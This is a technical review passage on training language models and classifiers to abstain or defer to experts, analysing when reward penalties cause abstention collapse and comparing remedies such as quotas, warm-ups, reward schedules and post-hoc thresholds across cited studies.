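In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining when training two models on multiple-choice medical questions. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an abstention reward of r sets the confidence threshold for answering at (1 + r)/2. Before training, Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-4B answered 67.5%.

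| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Granite abstained on most or all questions at the two thresholds above its average accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above every threshold, and it answered more than half of the questions at each one. These results fit the condition on average accuracy, but they don't prove that Granite collapsed. The copy of Granite trained with an abstention reward of 0 got 15% of questions right and 6% wrong. At a reward of 0.3, that would score about 0.32 points per question, against 0.30 for always abstaining. With around 100 test questions, the difference is too small to show that answering some questions was better than abstaining on all of them.

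In the same study, Granite stopped abstaining entirely on open-ended mathematics problems after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. It had abstained on only 0.03% of them before training, and Jha and colleagues explain that this was too rare for training to reinforce abstention.

### Training runs that did not collapse

Error penalties have also worked well. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models using GRPO and questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. When the models also received retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong to 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and it abstained on the remaining 24%. It abstained on 84.5% of a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, so it had clearly learned to abstain selectively.

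Che and colleagues see no contradiction with their theory. With λ at 1, GRPO's effective penalty equals the intended one, and answering everything may not have lost points on average in that training data, especially with documents to help. Llama's results before training support this, since it already got more questions right than wrong. Che and colleagues add that a rising reward doesn't rule out a collapse, but that can't explain these results, because a collapsed model scores about zero and the trained Llama scored 0.37 points per question.

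Wei and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG without documents. Before training, it got 30.6% of the questions right and 48.1% wrong. If its training questions were equally hard, answering everything would have lost points on average. After training, it got 24.9% right and 8.7% wrong, so it abstained on about two thirds of the questions but still scored 0.16. Meeting Che and colleagues' condition on average accuracy may therefore not be enough to cause a collapse in practice. They describe their conditions as necessary, and prove the collapse only for a simplified model.

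Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, which sets the threshold at 0.75, far above its accuracy. It abstained on only 33.7% of questions. GRPO's division by the spread of rewards might explain why it didn't collapse. If answers had become rare, the effective threshold would have dropped to one half. Llama was right slightly more than half the time when it answered, so training would have pushed it back towards answering. The same effect would also make the model answer questions the designer wanted it to abstain on. Under its training rewards, the model scored about 0.52 points per question, barely more than the 0.50 it would have earned by always abstaining.

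## What decides whether a given training run collapses?

Wei and colleagues' results with Qwen suggest that Che and colleagues' condition on average accuracy doesn't determine how a training run will end. Bottman and Oblomkov try to predict the outcome from the payoffs and the success rate of the model's attempts, which they measure before training.

### A sure payoff against a gamble

In their setup, the model can take a sure option, which always pays b, or make an attempt, which pays r if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If attempts succeed with probability p, an attempt is worth pr on average. If k of the n outputs in a GRPO group take the sure option, the group averages (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting this from b and from pr gives the mean score of each option:

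- sure option: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
- attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

Suppose b is 0.6, r is 1, p is 0.5 and two of eight outputs take the sure option. Those two score +0.075 each and the attempts average −0.025, so training makes the sure option more likely. A different mix of the two options would change the size of these scores but not their signs. Whenever pr/b is below 1, the sure option scores higher on average in groups that contain both, and attempts become rarer. When pr/b is above 1, attempts become more common.

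With an error penalty of λ, abstaining is the sure option. Adding λ to every reward gives b = λ for abstaining, 1 + λ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering and abstaining have the same expected reward at the critical penalty, λ = p/(1 − p). Bottman and Oblomkov's small Qwen model got 70.1% of its grade-school mathematics problems right when it answered, so its critical penalty is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

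This is Chow's rule with an average success rate instead of the confidence on a single question, and pr < b is the same condition as Che and colleagues'. An ideal model would apply the rule to each question separately, but the mathematics model did so only partly. At four times the critical penalty, it learned to abstain even on problems it had solved in all eight samples before training. Below the critical penalty, it kept answering most of the problems on which its success rate was too low to justify answering.

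### Seven tests

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven conditions, and the sure option differs between them. Four conditions use Datalog, a simple logic language. The model reads some facts and rules and decides whether a goal follows from them. If it says the goal doesn't follow, it must list everything that does follow, and a checker verifies the list. If it says the goal follows, it earns 0.6 even without a valid proof. Two other conditions use Python functions. The model earns 0.3 for calling a function correct, which nobody checks, or r for calling it buggy and giving an input on which it fails.

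In these six conditions the sure option is an unchecked verdict, so a collapsed model confidently labels buggy programs correct. The sure option is "I don't know" only in the seventh condition, the mathematics task. The arithmetic is the same in all seven, but the first six results apply to deferral only by analogy.

| Task and starting model | p before training | Highest pr/b at which every run collapsed | Lowest pr/b at which every run survived |
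|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, but some of the brackets are wide, and most of their endpoints are based on one run each. Changing p within one model gives better evidence. Extra training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists raised the three-step model's success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. With the same payoffs, all three runs that started from the original model collapsed, and none of the three that started from the improved model did.

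In two conditions, runs also survived slightly below 1. These exceptions led Bottman and Oblomkov to look at how p changes during training.

### A race between improving and giving up

A model that attempts a task and learns which attempts succeed gets better at it. If pr/b starts slightly below 1, attempts become rarer but more successful, which Bottman and Oblomkov call a race. If p rises above b/r while attempts are still common, training begins to favour them and the model recovers. If attempts stop first, the model has none left to learn from, so the collapse is permanent.

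A control experiment tests this explanation by removing the possibility of improving. It gives the reward r at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate, instead of checking the attempt. The average reward for an attempt is the same at the start as with real checking, but better attempts don't increase it. In nine matched pairs of Datalog runs with ratios below 1, all nine runs with random rewards collapsed. Of the nine runs with real checking, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. At ratios above 1, where the model doesn't need to improve, both runs with random rewards survived.

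The clearest comparison is the two-step task at a ratio of 0.95. All four checked runs at first attempted fewer of the instances that called for an attempt, reaching lows between 6% and 48%. They then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to 1.06 or 1.07. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the attempts with the original model's results on the same instances and found that choosing easier instances explained only about 1 of the 12 percentage points gained in success rate.

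The mathematics runs fit the same account. At a penalty of 2.9, answering earns more reward than abstaining, on average, only if the model is right more than 75% of the time. The model started at 70%, passed 75% within 40 steps, and still answered 94% of held-out problems at the end. At a penalty of 9.4, the threshold was 90%. Accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, but the model almost stopped answering within 80 steps, and both runs ended with at least 99% abstention. No run on this task used random rewards, so the evidence for a race is weaker here. However, accuracy also rose to 79% under a penalty so mild that the model hardly ever abstained, which suggests that it was improving and not just skipping hard problems.

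Close to the threshold, chance determines whether a run collapses. Two runs at a ratio of 0.93 looked alike for the first 30 steps, and the one that eventually recovered fell faster after that. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore built a simulation that predicts only the odds of each outcome. In the simulation, p rises in proportion to the share of attempts, up to a limit. They fitted it to runs at other ratios. For two-step Datalog, it predicts that a run could go either way at ratios of about 0.92 to 0.95. Before the three-step Datalog runs at 0.92 finished, they recorded a prediction that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of winning within 160 steps and that every run with random rewards would collapse. None of the three checked runs won, and all three with random rewards collapsed.

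The collapsed Datalog models still had the information they needed. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear classifier to the original model's internal activations to detect whether a goal follows from the rules. When they applied the same classifier, unchanged, to ten collapsed two-step models, it ranked a goal that follows above one that doesn't 92–99% of the time. This resembles Che and colleagues' finding that a model that had stopped answering was still right when forced to answer.

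### The early dip

Some runs above the threshold also moved towards the sure option at first. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen code model initially labelled 66% of buggy programs as buggy. That share fell to 0% by step 30 and recovered only to 39% by step 100, when training ended.

The cause lies in the other half of the training set. For correct programs, "correct" is the right verdict, and training reinforces it. But the model's verdicts on different programs depend on the same parameters, so the update also makes it more likely to call buggy programs correct. Bottman and Oblomkov derive that a small GRPO step makes attempts more likely only if

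p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c)/(W_t × b).

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model's verdict still varies. W_t measures how much the verdict varies on buggy programs, and W_o measures the same on correct ones. Each program adds h(1 − h) to W_t or W_o, where h is the chance that the model calls it buggy, so an even split adds 0.25 and a verdict that never varies adds 0. The difference in reward between the right and the wrong verdict on a correct program is c, which equals b in the code task. The strength of the spillover is s, which is 0 if updates on correct programs don't change the verdicts on buggy ones, and 1 if they change them as much as updates on buggy programs do.

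Bottman and Oblomkov used the models' gradients to measure s, which was 0.89 for the Qwen code model and 0.99 for Phi. Wavering was about equal on the two kinds of program, so κ started at nearly 1. In terms of the plain success rate, pr/b had to exceed about 2.1 for attempts to increase from the first step. As the model settles on the correct programs, W_o and κ shrink towards zero, and the threshold returns to 1. If a run starts with pr/b between 1 and 2.1, the rate of attempts therefore falls at first and rises later, provided that the model doesn't stop attempting altogether.

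Training the Qwen model only on buggy programs removes κ, and the dip disappeared in the one run trained this way. After ten steps, the model classified 92% of buggy programs as buggy, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But with no correct programs in training to counteract this tendency, by step 30 it classified every correct program as buggy too.

### Paying too much for attempts

The spillover also works in the other direction. If the reward for successful attempts is too high, updates on buggy programs push the model to call correct ones buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from the same gradient measurements that this would begin at a ratio of about 2.2.

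| Model | pr/b in training | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | before training | 66% | 80% |
| Qwen 3B | 2 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen 3B | 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5 | before training | 65% | 74% |
| Phi-3.5 | 2 | 66% | 78% |
| Phi-3.5 | 3 | 87% | 52% |

On an equal mix of buggy and correct programs, the Qwen model's verdicts would be right 73% of the time before training, 76.5% after training at a ratio of 2, and 69% after training at a ratio of 3. There was one run at each setting, so the ceiling could be anywhere between 2 and 3. On these tasks, attempts rise from the start without harming the other verdicts only at ratios between about 2.1 and 2.2. In the Datalog task the ceiling was higher, at about 4, and no run reached it.

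Every problem in the mathematics task had an answer, so the task had only one class of items. Adding unanswerable questions would create a second class, and training on them could lead the model to abstain on ordinary questions too.

### Reading a collapse and a recovery

Mohamadi and colleagues saw one training run recover and another collapse on logic puzzles. In the model trained with λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell to 10% by step 300, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. The model trained with λ = 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle, even though the λ = 10 model's policy would have scored well at that penalty. Both runs used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, and neither had a KL anchor, so neither mechanism can explain the difference.

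Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the spike as a model learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov instead propose the race as the explanation, in which the model improved before its answers ran out at λ = 10 but not at λ = 20. The two runs may have started close together, since the ratio pr/b is 1.10p at λ = 10 and 1.05p at λ = 20. If the success rate p were 85%, the ratios would be 0.94 and 0.89. On two-step Datalog, the first value is inside the contested band and the second is below it. This is only an illustration, because nobody has tested the race on these runs, for example by repeating them with random rewards.

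The length limit is one of at least two other candidates. Before training, the model ran past 4,096 tokens on about a quarter of easy puzzles and 90% of hard ones. A cut-off answer lost 1.5λ points, or 15 at λ = 10. Even if the model had solved every easy puzzle it finished, answering them would have averaged 0.75 − 0.25 × 15 = −3 points. The race could therefore have been to learn to write shorter answers, which could have made answering worthwhile again without any improvement in logic.

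Che and colleagues offer the other candidate explanation, that a model recovers once it can tell easy questions from hard ones, even if its answers haven't improved. The continued abstention on hard puzzles fits this explanation well. Forcing the model to answer easy puzzles at step 80 and again at step 300 would help separate the two, since only the race explanation requires accuracy to have risen. The collapse at λ = 20 may not have been permanent either, since training lasted 312 steps and Che and colleagues' larger model took more than 6,000 to recover.

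A penalty of 10 had different effects on other tasks. On hard competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model went through an unstable phase of high abstention and then settled at 34%. On medical questions, a smaller model abstained 99.6% of the time. This resembles the collapse at λ = 20, but abstaining may have been the best policy available to the model at that penalty. The most cautious of the other medical copies, trained with λ = 5, answered 7% of questions and got 87% of those right. At a penalty of 10, it would lose about 0.03 points per question and the less cautious copies would lose more, so always abstaining would score better than any of them.

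### When only right answers earn a reward

Many developers train models on problems with known answers and reward only correct ones, so b is 0 and abstaining never scores higher than answering, as under right-or-wrong grading. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a medical model this way, and it answered 99.98% of questions and got half of them wrong. On competition mathematics, the corresponding model abstained 0.08% of the time.

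Such training can also remove a model's existing tendency to decline. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition problems and then gave them unanswerable problems, such as ones missing a necessary number. Every prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 0% or 1%. Every problem in the training set had an answer, so never declining was the right policy there, and the models carried it over to problems where it was wrong.

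Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" only on those. Three of the models declined 79–85% of the unanswerable word problems. The fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, declined only 4% and learned to decline reliably only when the share was raised to 30%. Accuracy on ordinary problems usually fell by a few percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school mathematics.

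This reward teaches a model to recognise defective questions, since "I don't know" still earns nothing on a sound question that is too hard for it. The habit carried over to unanswerable factual questions, which two of the models declined at least 94% of the time. But the tests included no answerable factual questions, so the models may simply have become less likely to answer anything that wasn't mathematics. *Abstain-R1* (2026) makes blanket refusal less rewarding by giving 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing.

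*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found the same loss of refusals in agents that search Wikipedia to answer questions. When refusing earned nothing, the agents refused less than 2% of the time and got about half of the questions wrong. The effect of a fixed reward for refusing depended heavily on the starting model. Some runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and others from a copy first trained on 5,000 examples of a stronger model's searches.

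| Reward for refusing | Ordinary model: right | Ordinary model: refused | Prepared model: right | Prepared model: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.20 | 0% | 92.1% | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| 0.80 | not tested | not tested | 42.6% | 44.1% |

The ordinary model's collapse at a refusal reward of 0.05 was severe, because the same model could learn to earn nearly ten times as much by answering. Preparing it first raised its success rate before the reward for refusing took effect, which is the remedy implied by the race explanation. The preparation also made a difference when unanswerable questions made up 30% of the training data: the ordinary model refused 52% of the test questions and the prepared one refused 2%.

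But the simple threshold doesn't explain the prepared model's result at 0.80. That model was right about 53% of the time before reinforcement learning, which puts pr/b at 0.66, well inside the range where Datalog runs collapsed, yet it answered more than half of the questions. This is probably because these runs used standard GRPO, whose normalisation of rewards moves the effective threshold to one half once answers are rare. A reward of 0.80 then acts like a lower one, which would keep a model that is right 75% of the time when it answers from collapsing. By the same arithmetic, a reward of 0.05 acts like 0.50, which could cause collapse in a model that still gets most of its answers wrong.

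## Can a quota or a moving price prevent collapse?

A designer who doesn't know the right price for a handover can set a quota instead, such as "answer 80% of the cases". A policy that answers exactly 80% of its cases can't always defer or never defer. But every quota implies a price. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek compare three versions of the abstention problem: a fixed price for each declined case, a limit on risk, and a minimum coverage. They prove that the same kind of policy is optimal for all three. It answers when its chance of error is below some threshold, declines when it is above, and may have to choose at random when it is exactly at the threshold.

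### The price behind a quota

Suppose a system must answer at least a share ω of its cases, with as few errors as possible. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers input x and 0 if it declines. Lagrange's method for problems with constraints adds a charge, μ, for falling short of the quota, and minimises

average of [(1 − p(x)) × g(x)] + μ × (ω − average of g(x)).

Answering x adds 1 − p(x) to the expected errors and reduces the penalty by μ, so the system should answer when 1 − p(x) is below μ. This is Chow's rule with a penalty of μ for declining. If the quota instead limits how many cases can go to an expert, the same calculation gives the deferral penalty c, and the system should defer when a(x) − p(x) exceeds c.

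In the earlier example, easy, medium and hard cases make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the total, and the system's error rates on them are 5%, 30% and 60%. To answer 80% of cases, it should decline only the hard ones, which it will do at any price of declining between 0.30 and 0.60. But no price alone produces 60% coverage. Just below 0.30 the system answers 50% of cases, and just above 0.30 it answers 80%. At exactly 0.30, answering a medium case has the same expected loss as declining it, so the system has to answer a random third of the medium cases to meet a 60% quota.

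A limit on the overall error rate also differs from the threshold it implies for each case. If at most 10% of answers may be wrong, the best policy answers all the easy cases and about 42% of the medium ones, for a coverage of 62.5%. The implied threshold is a 30% chance of error, because the lower error rate on easy cases offsets some riskier answers. A policy that declined every case with more than a 10% chance of error would answer only half the cases.

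Ties like these are common when a system's confidence takes few values. Arora and colleagues trained a small language model to state its confidence in mathematical answers, and it used only 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A threshold on those numbers allows four levels of coverage, including 0% and 100%. If a system gives every case the same confidence, it can meet a 60% quota only by answering a random 60%. Its coverage then looks healthy even though it selects cases no better than chance.

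### What a quota leaves open

A quota fixes how many cases the system defers, but not which ones. In the three-group example, where the expert is right 97% of the time, a system that meets a 20% quota by deferring the hard cases reaches a final accuracy of 87.9%. If it meets the quota by deferring only easy cases, it reaches 76.9%.

A quota can also become wrong when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the fee is 0.40, so the system should defer only the hard cases, and a designer sets a quota of 20% to match. Later, half of the cases are hard, 30% are medium and 20% are easy. A system that keeps to the quota answers most of the hard cases itself. Its final accuracy is 71.4%, and it earns 0.634 points per case after fees. Deferring all the hard cases would raise accuracy to 88.5% and earn 0.685 points per case.

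Keeping the old confidence threshold would produce that better policy, but it would send the expert two and a half times as many cases. If the expert can't take that many, the quota is a real constraint and the fee has to change. When the expert can take only 20% of cases, the implied fee rises to 0.57, which is the expert's advantage on a hard case.

With several experts, each limit on workload implies its own fee. The system should send a case to the expert with the highest accuracy minus fee, if that exceeds p(x). An expert with time to spare has a fee of zero, and an overloaded expert's fee rises until the workload fits. If one radiologist is right on 97% of scans of every kind and another on 92%, the first one's fee settles at 0.05. The two then tie on every deferred scan, so the system can divide the scans between them in any way that respects the limit. This method assumes that accuracy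 doesn't depend on workload, which is doubtful for people.

### Training towards a coverage target

*SelectiveNet*, the 2019 method of Geifman and El-Yaniv, includes the quota in the training loss. The network has one output that predicts the label and another that decides whether to answer. The loss is the average prediction loss on the answered cases plus 32 times the square of any shortfall in coverage, the share of cases answered. The slope of that penalty acts as a price that rises as coverage falls, from 0.64 at one percentage point below the target to 6.4 at ten points below.

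Under a quota, errors on declined cases don't count, so the network could choose which cases to answer before it has learned anything useful about the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore add a third output that predicts the label for every training case, and its prediction loss makes up half of the total loss. This output is used only to train the layers that all the outputs share. They warn that without it, the network tends to overfit to the wrong subset of cases.

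The trained networks still missed their targets on new images. On CIFAR-10, a target of 70% produced 77.3% coverage, and a target of 95% produced 91.0%. An ordinary network with a confidence threshold chosen on its training images did worse, with coverage of 60.2% and 82.3% for the same targets. Choosing the threshold on separate images, which don't need labels, corrects this. With 5,000 such images, coverage should 95% of the time be within about two percentage points of the target, as long as new images come from the same mix.

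The designer must still choose the target coverage. The *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a later variant that instead learns the coverage by adding a penalty proportional to the share of cases left out. The designer must then choose the penalty's weight, which acts as a price on leaving cases out.

### Learning to classify before learning to abstain

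Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat each prediction as a bet. The network divides its stake among the labels and a reserve. A stake on the right label pays o times its value, the reserve keeps its value, and the rest is lost. The loss is

−log( q(y) + q(reserve)/o ).

If o is below 1, even a winning bet loses money, so the best policy always reserves everything. If o is greater than the number of labels, the best policy never keeps a reserve. The best policy can depend on the input only when o is between these values. The formula implies that reserving everything is best on an input only if no label's probability exceeds 1/o, which is about 45% when o is 2.2.

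On CIFAR-10, networks trained with o below 6.3 nevertheless learned to abstain on every image. A trained network gets about 94% of these images right, so these payoffs don't make abstaining on every image worthwhile. The collapse probably happens because an untrained network gives each of the ten labels a probability of about 10%, which makes abstaining the better choice on every image. The push towards the true label also weakens as that label's share shrinks, as with the loss based on 1 − t.

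Training with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data) prevented the collapse. The best single network used o = 2.2, a value at which training had failed without this warm-up. The table compares its error rates on answered CIFAR-10 images with those of SelectiveNet and of an ordinary network that answers when its highest softmax share is large enough.

| Coverage | Ordinary confidence | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers, o = 2.2 |
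|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% |

Later results were less favourable to the learned selectors. On one dataset in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 11.4% at a target coverage of 90%, compared with 10.3% for ordinary confidence. At 85%, SelectiveNet had the lower error rate, 8.1% compared with 9.2%. Each figure is uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points, so neither method is clearly better. Deep Gamblers did much worse on this dataset, with error rates of about 22% at both targets.

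Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, combined a warm-up with a price that changes automatically. They wanted a network to abstain on training images with unreliable labels. If s is the share for abstaining and L is the cross-entropy among the labels, the loss for a case is

(1 − s) × L + α × log(1/(1 − s)).

If α is very large, the network never abstains, and if α is close to zero, the network can abstain on everything with almost no penalty. Between these extremes, training raises s as long as α is below (1 − s) × L. The right value of α therefore depends on the classifier's current loss, which changes during training.

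Thulasidasan and colleagues train without abstention for the first 20 of 200 epochs, keeping a running average of the loss. They then set α to 1/64 of that average and raise it steadily. By the formula above, this starting value pushes a case with an average loss towards an abstention share of about 98%, so the network at first abstains on all but the easiest images. It abstains less as α rises and the classifier improves.

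In one test, 10% of the training images had random labels and a smudge marking them. Abstention on the training images fell to about 10%, and at its best point the network abstained on almost exactly the smudged test images. Later it began to memorise the random labels instead, so the designers still had to choose when to stop training.

### Tying the reward to the success rate

A classifier can learn from a labelled image even if the network would have abstained on it. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection, so a badly timed price can do more damage. In SafeMaze, most fixed fallback rewards led to a constant policy, but Arora and colleagues noticed that training worked when the reward was below the network's success rate. They therefore tried setting the reward to a fraction of the current success rate. This produced usable policies, although policies trained with their own objective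 reached the goal more often and made fewer errors.

On math problems, the moving reward led to the opposite collapse. Arora and colleagues used fractions from 0 to 0.8, each with a matching instruction about how cautious to be. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained on fewer than 0.5% of problems from around step 260 until training ended at step 1,500. The 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate first rose to about 30%, then abruptly fell below 0.5% around step 850. By the end of training, about 57% of that model's outputs were wrong.

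How this reward is calculated probably explains the result. The success rate counts abstentions as failures, so a model that answers half of the problems and gets 60% of those right has a success rate of 0.30. With a fraction of 0.8, abstaining earns 0.24, while answering earns 0.60 on average. The reward for abstaining falls as the model abstains more, which discourages permanent abstention. But answering always earns more on average than abstaining, so a model that can't yet recognise the problems it will fail learns to answer all of them.

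Arora and colleagues' own objective moves the price separately for each problem. It maximises

(1 − f) × log(chance of success) + f × log(1 − chance of error).

In a group with S successes and F fallbacks, each success gets a weight of (1 − f)/S + f/(S + F), and each fallback gets f/(S + F). At f = 0.4, a fallback gets about 40% of the weight of a success when fallbacks are very rare, but only 2% when the group has one success and 31 fallbacks, so a rare success has a strong effect on training. This only works if the group contains a success. In SafeMaze at f = 0.8, networks that made 16 or 32 attempts per update still collapsed to the fallback, while one that made 64 kept solving some mazes.

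### Judging difficulty from the model's own answers

*TIAR* uses GRPO with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. After GRPO has scored a group, TIAR adds 1 − 2p̂ to the score of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of the group's answers that are right. With one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, p̂ is 0.25, and each abstention's score rises from about 0.38 to 0.88. A larger abstention reward would weaken learning from rare right answers, but TIAR avoids this because it leaves the scores of right and wrong answers unchanged.

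However, the adjustment switches from positive to negative as accuracy rises past one half, which is already the threshold under the original rewards. TIAR therefore pushes harder towards the same policy instead of moving the threshold. It also does nothing when a group contains only abstentions, so it can't get a model that has stopped answering to start again.

The measured benefit is small. On AbstentionBench, a collection of tests with answerable and unanswerable questions, TIAR had a better abstention score than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and average accuracy was almost the same (72.6% against 72.7%). Multiplying the adjustment by 0.3 sharply lowered both measures, which is odd because the full adjustment and no adjustment each worked well. Each setting had only one training run, so chance could explain much of these differences.

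Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that Llama 3.1 8B learned to abstain on every question when they trained it with the same fixed rewards in batches of 64. They attribute this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always scores above average. Among the groups that mixed abstentions with answers, these were the most common.

KARL bases the reward on whether any output in the group is right. If at least one is right, right answers get 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both get −1. If none is right, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1. In the first stage, half of the questions use this reward, and the other half give 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward. The table shows results for Llama on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

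| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |
| Group-based reward throughout | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Plain reward on all questions in the first stage | 55.5% | 0% | 44.5% |

In the last row, the model stopped abstaining during the first stage. The second stage rewarded abstaining on questions the model couldn't answer, but the model never abstained again, so it never received that reward.

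With the group-based reward, the more a model abstains, the higher its chance of success must be to make answering worthwhile. If a group contains m answers, each correct with probability p, an abstention earns 1 when all of them are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)^m. Answering therefore earns more on average when p exceeds (1 − p)^m. This threshold is about 0.20 with seven answers in the group, but 0.50 with only one. This may be why the group-based reward on its own produced so much abstention, and why the first stage helps.

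Whether KARL is better than fixed rewards depends on the error penalty λ. For Llama, KARL gave 7.8 percentage points more right answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it scores higher if λ is below 1.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, it gave 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong answers, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% with fixed rewards, so it scores higher only if λ is below about 0.75. At λ = 1, the penalty used in the fixed-reward training, the fixed-reward Qwen model scores higher, even though it abstained on 83% of questions.

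KARL adapted to a different mix of questions without a quota. The Llama model abstained on 9.1% of ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, compared with 40.6% of Natural Questions. The original model got 82% of the science questions right, so a quota carried over from Natural Questions would have discarded many right answers.

### Paying generously, then cutting

Bottman and Oblomkov change the reward once, at a point they can calculate. Their threshold compares the average reward for an attempt, pr, with the sure payoff b, where p is the success rate and r is the reward for passing the checker. They first train with a high r so that p rises. When p is high enough for pr/b to exceed 1 at the intended payoffs, they lower r to its intended value.

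The model trained on two-step Datalog proofs for 100 steps with a generous reward, which was then cut to a level that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95. By then the success rate had risen from 0.77 to 0.87, so the actual ratio was 1.06. Over the next 100 steps, the model attempted 89–99% of the instances that called for an attempt, avoiding the deep dip that models trained with the lower reward from the start went through before recovering.

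The checker matters during the generous phase. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded attempts at random in that phase, the success rate didn't improve, and the model's attempt rate dropped to 29% after the cut. But it recovered to 83%, even though the ratio at the cut was only 0.93.

The benefit was larger for three-step proofs. For these, the generous phase was the extra training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists. After the cut, the attempt rate stayed at 67% or higher in all three runs and ended at 78–82%. Without the generous phase, it fell to 4–15% and had recovered only to 20–47% by the end of training.

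The schedule can help only if, under the intended payoffs, answering is not worthwhile for the original model but is for the improved one. In the mathematics task, for example, the small Qwen model's improvement under a mild error penalty would raise the highest penalty at which answering is worthwhile on average from about 2.3 to 3.8. A designer who wanted a penalty of 3 could start with a milder one and raise it later, but a penalty of 10 would still be too high.

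Bottman and Oblomkov tested the schedule only on Datalog, where the sure option is also the right verdict on half of the instances, which keeps it in use during the generous phase. Nothing similar keeps "I don't know" in use if every training question has an answer, and KARL's run with only the plain reward in its first stage lost abstention in this way. To use the schedule for abstention, a designer would have to reward "I don't know" on some questions from the start.

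## Is it better to learn when to defer, or to learn confidence and set the threshold later?

The remedies so far all include the penalty for deferring in training. A designer can instead train a system to answer and to estimate its chance of being right, then use the penalty afterwards to set the threshold for deferring. The penalty then can't distort training, and changing it doesn't require a new model.

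Narasimhan and colleagues proposed this for classifiers after finding that a fee in the loss makes them underfit. They train one network without a fee to estimate the label probabilities and, separately, the expert's accuracy. In use, the system defers if the expert's estimated accuracy minus the fee exceeds the probability of the best label. With estimates of 0.95 for the expert and 0.90 for the best label, it defers at a fee of 0.02 and answers at a fee of 0.10. They prove that the policy's average loss exceeds the best possible by at most

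(1 + c) × (error in the label probabilities) + 2 × (error in the expert's estimated accuracy),

where the first error is a sum over the labels and both are averages over inputs. At a fee of 0.10, errors of 0.02 and 0.01 allow at most 0.042 of extra loss.

Their other method suits classifiers whose probabilities are unreliable. It freezes the trained classifier and trains only the deferral rule, using the classifier's actual mistakes. Changing the fee requires retraining the rule, but retraining can't damage the classifier. The method did better than thresholding in a synthetic test where the classifier was too simple to estimate probabilities well. On three sets of photographs, thresholding was slightly better, and both methods beat the joint losses at most deferral rates, especially when the system deferred few images.

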